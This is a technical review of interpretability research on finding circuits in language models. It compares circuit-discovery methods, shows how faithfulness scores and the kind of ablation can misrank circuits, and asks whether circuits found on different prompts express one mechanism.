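| IOI | 963 edges | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-than | 235 edges | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Docstrings | 24 edges | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronyms | 8 heads | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

For IOI and greater-than, each method found a different circuit in every one of its 30 runs. The EAP-IG circuits for greater-than were as good on average as the hand-found circuit, so the hand-found circuit's 235 edges are not the only 235 that work. For acronyms, where circuits are made up of whole heads, EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC each found only four to six different circuits in 30 runs. Lists of heads may therefore vary less between runs than lists of edges.

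The researchers also replaced random edges of the hand-found IOI circuit with random edges from outside it. Average agreement was 99.0% after they replaced one of the 963 edges, 94.7% after they replaced 48, and 66.2% after they replaced 193.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Choosing the most faithful of several circuits of the same size seems natural. To test this rule, the researchers scored circuits by KL divergence on one set of 100 prompts and measured their agreement with the model on another. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better KL score agreed less with the model on the second set.

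The table shows the share of misranked pairs among circuits found by the same method, pooled over the four tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in those pairs.

| Method | Interchange ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
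| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With interchange ablation, the average loss is only one or two points. One point is one prompt out of 100, so chance differences between the two sets of prompts probably explain some of these cases. The two measures also differ, since KL divergence compares all the probabilities, while agreement depends only on the chosen answer.

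Some errors are much larger. Among randomly edited versions of the greater-than circuit, ranking by faithfulness under zero ablation put the worse circuit first in 53.4% of pairs, about as often as choosing at random would, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

The researchers argue that ablation itself causes many of these errors, because the remaining parts receive inputs they would not get in the intact model. They took 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the intact model's values on some of the ablated connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs.

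They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and counted a success if at least one worked on both sets of prompts. The result supports their explanation but doesn't provide a better score, because the restored values may carry information that the circuit couldn't compute.

### Changing the ablation

In 2024 Miller and colleagues gave an early systematic warning that a circuit's score and members both depend on the kind of ablation used. The effect on size can be large. ACDC's docstring circuit, for example, nearly doubled in size under zero ablation.

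The kind of ablation can also change which of two existing circuits looks better. With the same edited greater-than circuits and the same measure of behaviour, the share of misranked pairs was 4.4% with interchange ablation, 6.2% with mean ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. But the researchers always used interchange ablation to decide which circuit counted as better, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

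No kind of ablation is always the worst. In comparisons between the hand-found IOI circuit and edited versions of it, ranking by faithfulness put 33.9% of pairs in the wrong order with mean ablation but only 3.9% with zero ablation.

### Changing the prompts

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) tests how much a circuit changes when the prompts use different words. In the task, a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three samples of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

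Overlap in the table is the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. The edge counts are calculated from the published proportions of edges and the graph sizes.

| Model | Average share of edges | Approximate edges | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 410 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 1,400 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
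| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 3,500 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 910 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 2,300 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

These counts are about a third of the earlier estimates for the same circuits. Those estimates assumed separate queries, keys and values, while the graphs in this study have one input per head.

The circuits for rare words were larger in every model except the smallest. In Pythia-410m, they contained 4.9% of the model's edges (about 3,900), compared with 4.1% (about 3,300) for the most common words. The researchers didn't find this pattern when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement.

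Changing the band lowers the overlap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Most of the variation appears even when only the sample of prompts changes. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits of equal size from the same band would share about 56% of their edges.

The researchers also compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but the test is easy to pass. The random edges didn't have to connect to one another, so many of them probably weren't on any path to the model's output. The comparison doesn't show whether a well-chosen alternative of the same size would do as well.

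### Do different circuits express one mechanism?

Two circuits with different edges may still describe the same computation, for example because the model can send the same information along several routes. The researchers tested this by taking the edges common to all five bands and adding the edges found in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band.

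Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were almost enough for the task. In every model except the smallest, they closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuits. For subject-verb agreement, these majority circuits had 28 to 367 edges, about as many as the individual circuits. They were also about as accurate on average.

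A control experiment suggests that the method would have detected different mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

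The evidence for a single mechanism is strong for this copying task, with two reservations. First, the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

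Second, the test's result depends on the kind of ablation. In Pythia-410m, the edges specific to one band raised accuracy on that band by 45 points with interchange ablation but by only 0.1 points with zero ablation, under which the circuits barely worked.

The conclusion also doesn't extend to every task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences about two people and sentences about three. The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in up to three models, keeping 5% of the edges, and tested each circuit on the other variants.

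| Task | Pairs that work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The researchers counted a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness exceeded their estimate of sampling noise, so some failures may be small, but others are large. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If the circuit for one kind of question works on another kind, but not the reverse, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

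All nine pairs for repeated sequences worked both ways. This agrees with the study of 75 circuits, whose main task was of the same kind. Only three of the 21 IOI pairs worked both ways, so differences between IOI circuits are more likely to reflect real differences in how the model handles the prompts.

Overlap between two circuits is a poor way to distinguish these cases. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways, 0.55 for pairs that worked one way and 0.45 for pairs that worked neither way.
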